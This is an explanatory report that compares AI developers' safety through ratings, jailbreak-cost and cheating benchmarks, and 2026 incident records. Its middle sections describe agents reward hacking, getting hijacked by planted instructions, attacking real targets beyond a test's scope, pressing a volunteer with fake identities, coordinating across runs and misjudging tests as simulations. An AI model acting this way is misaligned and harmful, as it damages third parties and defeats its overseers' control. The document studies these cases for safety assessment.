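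Written promises still matter, because outsiders can hold a company to them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make the promises more reliable, but it could also discourage companies from making precise ones, since a vague promise is harder to break. SaferAI's ratings create the opposite incentive by rewarding precision.

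SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and SaferAI's researchers disclose this in the paper. Help from the organisation that wrote the criteria would tend to produce a document that meets them, even if nobody scored it leniently. G42's score therefore gives less reason than the other companies' scores do to think that the company arrived at good commitments on its own. Readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores, but they can't correct for any advantage that SaferAI's advice gave the company.

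The results also go out of date quickly. SaferAI gave the highest score in the table to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with a substantially different version in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures above are best read as describing the frameworks in late 2025.

### AI Lab Watch and transparency ratings

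AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), covers a wider range of conduct. In each category, Stein-Perlman sets out what AI companies should do and gives each company a percentage. The July 2025 version rated Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. For planning, which means preparing in case dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety is hard, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four 0%. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13% and the other three 0%.

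One of Stein-Perlman's standards concerns a company's indirect contribution to risk. He wants companies to share information about incidents, risks and capabilities but to withhold some capability research. None of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators covers withholding capability research, so a company could speed up its rivals by publishing a powerful new training method without losing any marks for it in the index. Stein-Perlman's percentage shows how far a company meets his standard, but it can't be converted into weeks or months of faster progress. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026.

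Transparency ratings have the narrower purpose of measuring how much developers disclose about their models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. The AI Safety Index also measures some of this in its Information Sharing domain. Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI had published a specification and xAI some prompts, while the other six had published neither.

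Disclosure makes it easier to discover a dangerous practice, but it does not make the practice safe. A company that reported that its filters fail half the time would deserve a higher transparency score than one that kept quiet about excellent filters. Transparency may lower risk indirectly, if critics or regulators use the information to force an improvement, but a transparency score doesn't measure whether that happened.

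These ratings are also less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also gave the institute its evidence. The institute's list of each company's safety research started from one that Stein-Perlman compiled. The institute's own panel did all the grading, so the judgements are separate. But if SaferAI's criteria omit something important, or Stein-Perlman's list misses a line of research, the institute's AI Safety Index may well have the same gap. Agreement among the three ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

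### When a company stays silent

Companies control most of what outsiders can learn about them, so a company that has strong safeguards but doesn't discuss them looks the same from outside as a company that has none. The Future of Life Institute lists this among the main limitations of its ratings.

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places in the index, and the four that did not took the last four. Careful companies may have more to report, which would explain the pattern without any unfairness. But answering also helps a company directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. It also gives reviewers evidence they could not get elsewhere. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind had not published their whistleblowing policies, but they shared details of them with the institute.

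xAI had answered in every earlier edition and did not answer this time, when its score fell by 0.52 points. Its silence probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Reviewers also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of others, including minors, and that evidence did not depend on xAI's cooperation.

Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A company may have no reported cases because it treats its staff well, because staff are afraid to speak, or because few journalists cover it. Alibaba Cloud received a D- on governance despite a documented case of retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault, while Z.ai, with no reported case, received an F. The grades also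 cover company structure and written policies, which may explain the difference, so they are not a record of how the two companies have treated their employees.

National differences make a company's silence even harder to interpret. American companies commonly publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies work under binding rules that can require them to register algorithms and assess a service's security before launch. Penalties reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A Chinese company may therefore see less reason to publish its own policy. The institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain to help them account for this. It nevertheless attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

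There is a good argument for marking silent companies down anyway. Rewarding silence would encourage every company to hide its problems, and a regulator or customer can't rely on a safeguard that nobody outside the company has seen. The Future of Life Institute also says it wants the index to create reputational pressure by making practices visible and comparable, and a low grade for a company that discloses nothing makes sense for that purpose. But an estimate of the same company's risk should have a wide range because its safeguards are unknown, and an F suggests they are known to be poor.

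### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the first edition of the AI Safety Index that included it. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit the company's approach to developing AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

Part of this objection is plausible. Mistral releases open weights for many of its models, and one indicator is whether a company prevents people from removing safety protections by fine-tuning, which is hardly possible when anyone can download the weights. Mistral is also behind the frontier. If its models would cause little harm even without safeguards, it has less need for the elaborate precautions that reviewers look for at OpenAI or Anthropic.

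The institute designed its method to reject that second argument. Its grading scales use absolute standards, so reviewers expect the same of every company regardless of size or location. A company can't earn a good grade merely because it is small or its local peers are careless. But the grade also can't show whether a company's precautions are proportionate to the danger of its models.

The objection doesn't account for most of Mistral's result. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D- in Information Sharing, and much of what it lacked is unrelated to how it builds or releases models. An open-weight developer can publish a whistleblowing policy, answer a survey and publish a safety framework. Mistral promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one by the index's cut-off. Reviewers also found that its leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier AI.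 Its scores on safety benchmarks, which do come from tests of its models, were also poor.

### Why none of these ratings estimates contribution

The ratings leave out three things needed to estimate a company's contribution to catastrophic risk: how dangerous its models would be without safeguards, how it affects its rivals, and what would happen without the company.

The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for testing how dangerous their models are, regardless of the results. A company that tests whether its model can plan a cyberattack and publishes the result does well on that indicator even if the model succeeds. This is sensible for a rating of conduct, because marking companies down for bad results would discourage testing. But it means two companies can earn the same grade when one's model could help an attacker far more than the other's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026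 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

Suppose, very generously, that a company's score as a fraction of the maximum equalled the share of danger that its safeguards remove. Anthropic's 2.66 out of 4.3 would then mean that its safeguards remove 62% of the danger and leave 38%, while Mistral's 0.33 would mean 8% removed and 92% left. Anthropic would still carry more risk than Mistral if its models, without safeguards, were more than about 2.4 times as dangerous as Mistral's (92 ÷ 38). No rating includes an estimate of that ratio, which could easily be much higher for two companies so far apart in capability.

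In practice, the connection between grades and s is much looser. The overall score includes privacy, watermarking and whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Some of these suggest a responsible company, but none would stop a terrorist who had got past a model's filters. One reviewer also warned that companies could use safety comparisons to market their products as safer than the alternatives, even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

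The index contains almost nothing on how a company affects the pace of AI development. Several reviewers warned that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, and could permanently lose control of them. If the reviewers are right, these two companies may be adding more to that risk than any of the other seven. Both have the highest grades for Existential Safety, but this doesn't contradict the warning, because the grades reward research and monitoring, which both companies do more of than their competitors.

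The ratings also have no way to credit a company for no longer building frontier models. Stopping would sharply reduce the new risk the company creates, though models it had already released could still cause harm. The company would eventually drop off the AI Safety Index rather than rise to the top, because the institute selects companies that have capable models and keep investing in new ones.

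## What do model tests and recorded incidents show?

Outside tests depend less on what companies publish than ratings do. They also come closer to measuring how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and how much of that danger the safeguards remove. Recorded incidents add evidence about what AI agents have done to real targets, although most well-documented cases from 2026 began during tests.

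### The cost of defeating safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the safeguards of four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's researchers tested the models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that get harmful answers to more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one.

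| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

A gap this wide is strong evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had better protection against cheap, automated attacks, but weaker evidence about skilled attackers. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and $14,000 is a small sum for a government or an organised criminal group. The test also covered only one model from each company, and all four have since released newer ones.

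Only weeks earlier, somebody else had found a cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbreak prompted the US government's June order against the model, and Anthropic has since addressed the flaw, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. In December 2025, AISI reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Even good safeguards may therefore only delay a determined expert.

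Attackers can switch models, so the $14,000 cost of getting harmful answers from Fable 5 would prevent few attacks if Grok 4.5 could give them all the help they needed for $58 or less. That cost would matter a great deal if only Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could give that help. The prices measure how hard it is to get harmful answers, not how much each model's answers would help an attacker.

### Cheating and planted instructions

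The startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers more kinds of behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating by exploiting loopholes. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. The results below for Claude and Grok come from *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

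| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The spread among Google's models is larger than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Google's rank therefore depends on whether one picks its best, worst or most used model. Some of the spread may reflect improvement, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is older than the Gemini 4 models. But Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, and Gray Swan dates its reports on the two only six days apart.

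Google did much better at resisting hidden instructions. Gray Swan hijacked Gemini 4 Carbon within 15 attacks in 2.5% of cases, and Gemini 4 Argon slightly less often. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. iAfrica reports that open-weight models did worst overall. Google can rank first on this test and last on reward hacking because a model can resist outsiders' instructions and still cut corners on its user's task.

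Gray Swan placed four OpenAI models ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but another cheating test produced a different order. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next with 39%, so any OpenAI model in the comparison cheated at least that often. The Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%.

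OpenAI may have improved between the two tests, or its models may cheat less on Gray Swan's tasks than on CheatBench's. The wording of a task can also affect how often models cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. In both tests, Anthropic's models cheated relatively rarely and xAI's cheated often, and this shared pattern is better evidence than either test's exact percentages.

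Most reward hacking is harmless, but according to IT之家, Anthropic research from August found that models which learned to cheat in training also developed more serious forms of misalignment. If that finding holds for other developers' models, a high rate of cheating is some evidence about the risk of loss of control. A low rate is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the developer may have trained it to avoid only familiar kinds of cheating, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

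Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's protections against chemical and biological misuse:

- GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts involving chemical weapons and 2.9% of those involving biological weapons.
- Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% and 6.2% respectively.

These rates are low for each attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed at least once 51% of the time with Astra and 95% of the time with Neon. The fourfold gap on a single attempt would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an account before the fiftieth try. A single success is also much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, which is why FAR.AI and Gray Swan can report such different numbers for similar protections.

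In Gray Swan's public competition in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 participants broke any model, which suggests that skill matters a lot. An average across all participants is therefore a poor guide to what the best of them could do. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

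### What a refusal index includes

On the same day that Gray Swan launched its tracker, Artificial Analysis published its Safety Index, which covers 56 models. It combines four public tests with a fifth that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The requests concern harms that nearly everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and child abuse. The index also includes harmless requests of the same types, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

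Artificial Analysis deliberately left manipulation, bias and privacy out of its index, where the right answer often depends on judgement or context. It plans to add deception, malicious use of tools and theft of models later. The index currently measures how models answer requests, not what agents do on their own, so a model could get an excellent score and still break into another company's servers while trying to finish a task.

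The scores also combine harms of very different sizes. A model that improves on self-harm requests could rise in the index even if it gets slightly worse at refusing to help with a biological weapon. That may be acceptable to a customer choosing a chatbot, but a comparison of catastrophic risk would need separate results for weapons and cyberattacks.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters, because an attacker could do the same. This is a fair way to compare what attackers can get, but not how well developers trained their models to refuse.

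F5, a company that sells security products, found in August that capable models were often insecure. On its leaderboard of 31 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sixth for capability and 28th for security, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked tenth and 22nd. Three of the four open-weight models in the top ten for capability were in the bottom third for security. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, did better, ranking ninth for capability and tenth for security. Grok 4.5, a closed model, also combined high capability with low security.

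### Who funds the testers

The testers have commercial and financial ties to the industry, and these differ enough to matter when reading their results.

| Tester | Funding, clients and partners |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit that has raised over $30 million; worked with OpenAI to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards |
| Gray Swan | Startup that tests models for developers before release; a partner of Artificial Analysis |
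| Artificial Analysis | Developed the risk categories that accompany its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models |
| AISI | UK government body; developers give it special access, including versions of their models without some filters |

FAR.AI describes its fundraising and its work for OpenAI in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI, Gray Swan and AISI among the outside organisations that tested one developer's model before release. Gray Swan's changelog credits Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, so Meta apparently contributed to a test that could be used to compare it with its rivals.

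In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such ties make many evaluators less independent than they claim. He points to people who have moved between evaluators, AI companies and charities, and to funding from effective altruism, a movement that supports a lot of work on AI risk. One evaluator, Transluce, discloses enough for outsiders to judge its independence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

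None of this proves that anyone adjusted a result. OpenAI and Anthropic may have done well in the FAR.AI and Gray Swan tests because developers that work with testers have more chances to fix what the testers find. The FAR.AI test might still favour OpenAI if OpenAI's engineers had already prepared for FAR.AI's style of attack. F5 also reported a poor result for Grok 4.5, which supports FAR.AI's finding. F5's commercial interest would lead it to exaggerate weaknesses in models generally, rather than xAI's in particular. AISI relies on developers for access, but it has published some of the most damaging findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

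### AISI's tests of unsanctioned actions

AISI ran one of the few tests that compare how often different companies' agents attack unauthorised targets, though it had not intended to measure this (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

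| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with agents in other runs. It also left accounts behind, which some of those agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

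Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two had been equally likely to do so, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but agents in different runs shared accounts and instructions. The 17 actions are even less independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort.

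The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access, disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and given no instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agents fully understood that their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 judged the website it was using to be "genuinely real", though the model apparently still thought the volunteers were part of the exercise.

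AISI then designed a test for this behaviour. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compared three OpenAI models in a scenario simulated by other AI models, so the agents could not reach real targets. A supply-chain attack means planting malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to the local systems.

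OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim and AISI's result could both be true, since OpenAI's claim covers many kinds of behaviour and AISI tested one. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to try. Astra may also have detected that the scenario was a simulation and behaved differently because of it.

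In the September test, OpenAI's next flagship attacked much more often than the model AISI had compared with Mythos 5, so the July ranking could have been out of date within two months. The test does not show whether OpenAI's agents are safer than Anthropic's.

AISI's December results concern capability rather than conduct. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

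Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons why this result does not prove that the models can break into any company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also told the models exactly what to achieve, so the result is not evidence that they would attack without instructions.

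GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating lowers one part of OpenAI's contribution to risk, but its hacking ability raises the harm that a safeguard failure could cause. No test shows how to weigh these two effects against each other.

### The incidents of 2026 by company

OpenAI's best-known incident happened on 11–13 July, when its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. In its August investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. The agents also compromised accounts on other online services.

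OpenAI disclosed another case in August. The security firm Irregular was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to be isolated, but a configuration error gave the model internet access. It then exploited a basic weakness in a real website, which it treated as part of the exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

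Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and announced at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. These evaluations also used Irregular's environment, and the instructions said that Claude had no internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how each of the three models responded to signs that its target was real:

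- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 realised that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research prototype, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The order is encouraging, but three incidents are too few to show that newer Claude models stop more reliably. Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's July test is also a reason for caution.

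AISI cites an August Reuters report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Reuters attributed this to The Information, a technology news outlet. Outsiders can examine much less in a secondhand press report than in AISI's account of its own test, so Meta's case is hard to compare with the others.

A more recent AI-assisted attack, in late November, took down online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and many were still unavailable on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible when TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* appeared in early December. Nobody has publicly linked the attack to a particular developer, so outsiders can't assign any of the harm to one. Attackers also have good reason to hide which tools they use.

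### Why incident counts do not rank companies

The number of incidents that a company reports depends on four things:

reported incidents = runs × chance of an incident per run × share found × share disclosed

Suppose one company runs its agents 100,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident each time. It has 10 incidents, finds nine and discloses them all. A second company runs its agents 20,000 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident each time. It has 20, finds four and discloses two. The second company's agents are ten times as likely to cause an incident on each run, but the public sees nine incidents at the first company and two at the second.

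The actual differences in how thoroughly companies search could be at least as large. Anthropic found its three breaches only by going through more than 141,000 runs. After its July incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. A company that never searches will report nothing unless a victim or journalist discovers an incident.

Testing can cause incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both had models tested in Irregular's environment, where configuration errors let both companies' agents reach real targets. A company that never commissions such tests can't have that kind of incident, but it learns less about its agents.

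The rates also lack a common denominator. Anthropic found one breach for every 47,000 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one of every 12, a rate almost 4,000 times higher, even though Mythos 5 appears in both. Anthropic counted successful breaches across all the evaluation runs it reviewed, whereas AISI counted any action beyond the test's scope in a difficult task with open internet access.

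What counts as one incident also varies between sources. AISI split a few connected behaviours into 19 actions. Counted that way, the attack on Hugging Face would be a very large number of actions, but most accounts treat it as one event. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) grouped the AISI and Irregular disclosures because they came out on the same day, although the circumstances were quite different.

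A perfect count of small incidents would still be weak evidence about catastrophes. No recorded case came close to mass death or lasting loss of control, so estimates of those risks have to extrapolate from far smaller events. The absence of a catastrophe also hardly distinguishes a very safe industry from one ten times as dangerous. Suppose nine companies had each run frontier models for three years without a catastrophe, and their yearly risks were independent. The chance of that record would be 97% if each company's risk were 0.1% a year, 76% if it were 1%, and about 6% if it were 10%.

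Small incidents are more informative when they share steps with a larger one. An AI system that people could not stop would probably have to get out of its intended environment, deceive anyone who might intervene and perhaps work with other systems. Agents got out of their intended environment in the Hugging Face incident, and Mythos 5 agents showed forms of deception and cooperation in AISI's test. But all these agents were apparently pursuing tasks people had given them, and none is known to have sought lasting control. The incidents make parts of the loss-of-control scenario more plausible, but they don't show how often those parts would occur together.

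Controlled tests have a related weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside a test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Incidents happen in real conditions but lack a controlled comparison. Researchers can learn more by using one to guide the other, as AISI did when it based its September simulation on the July incident.

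### Detection and response

Incidents show how quickly an organisation notices a problem and what it does next. Dates are available for three cases. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the April date comes from Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure.

| Case | Agents acted | How the organisation found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | A week after the attack ended |
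| AISI's test | 25–28 July | General security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July | Up to three days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Review of past evaluation runs, disclosed on 30 July | Up to about three months |

For loss of control, these delays may matter more than the number of incidents. An agent that runs unnoticed for a week has far more time to copy itself, steal passwords or cause damage than one stopped within an hour. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but it acknowledges that the alert came from monitoring meant for other purposes and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

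The delays still aren't enough to rank Anthropic below OpenAI. Anthropic's three-month figure includes breaches it found through its own search, which another company might never have found. OpenAI learned about its incident faster partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack. A fair comparison would measure the time from an agent's first unauthorised action to the first alert, and would treat cases the developer found itself separately. It would also need a way to estimate how many cases nobody found.

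Who or what stopped the agents also matters. In AISI's test, a volunteer's suspicion prevented the worst outcome, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Only one of Anthropic's three models stopped by itself. A developer that relies on an alert outsider or on the model's own judgement has a weaker safeguard than one whose systems block the action automatically, even if no harm occurs in either case.

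Responses are easier to judge than rates because organisations describe specific changes. AISI said it would restrict internet access in its simulated networks, monitor evaluations as they run and check that agents can solve tasks by the intended route. It also planned an independent review by METR. OpenAI now says its safeguards for Astra must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the incidents. The organisations recognised particular failures, but outsiders mostly lack the evidence to tell whether they fixed them.

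*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries, above all extensive access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. With extensive access to non-public information, an auditor could find out how many times each company ran its agents, how thoroughly it searched the records and which incidents it did not disclose.

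## How does commercial pressure affect a developer's conduct?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026, their rivals could keep going. Commercial pressure makes such pauses hard to accept. It comes from fixed costs, competition for customers, and investors who expect growth.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of these incentives. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

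- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which sets how much a team minds a rival's success.

Each team's score is its capability c minus its level of safety precautions s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

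Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, so all teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its s by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

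s = µ / (e × n)

If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the results of the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* for a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
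| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself, which gives it less reason to avoid skimping on safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

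Lower enmity always reduces the risk, since a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but it has to stop the second from overtaking it. If the second team trails by Δ, it could win by taking slightly more than Δ fewer precautions than the leader. This stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own precautions to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust their precautions to the size of the lead.

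Racing also hurts the developers themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when all capabilities are known. In the first row of the table, the payoff is about 0.17 per team, whereas each could expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both teams would therefore gain from a safety agreement, although the weaker team could then win by breaking it.

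### Where the model fits the market badly

The model has one race and one prize, but the lead on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands about every seven weeks since early 2024, and several companies earn billions from their AI models at once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that choose in each of many rounds whether to follow safety precautions, and that share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions makes one team 50% faster than the other, it gets 60% of the market instead of all of it. The temptation to skip them is therefore smaller than in a winner-takes-all race, but the teams face it every round.

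The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter is also wrong for misuse, because attackers can use a poorly protected model from a company well behind the frontier. Precautions sometimes help a company commercially too, since businesses are more likely to trust an agent that stays within its instructions. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Unlike the teams in the model, Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

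Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team judges the danger correctly. A company whose leaders think catastrophe is very unlikely may skimp on safety even without much pressure.

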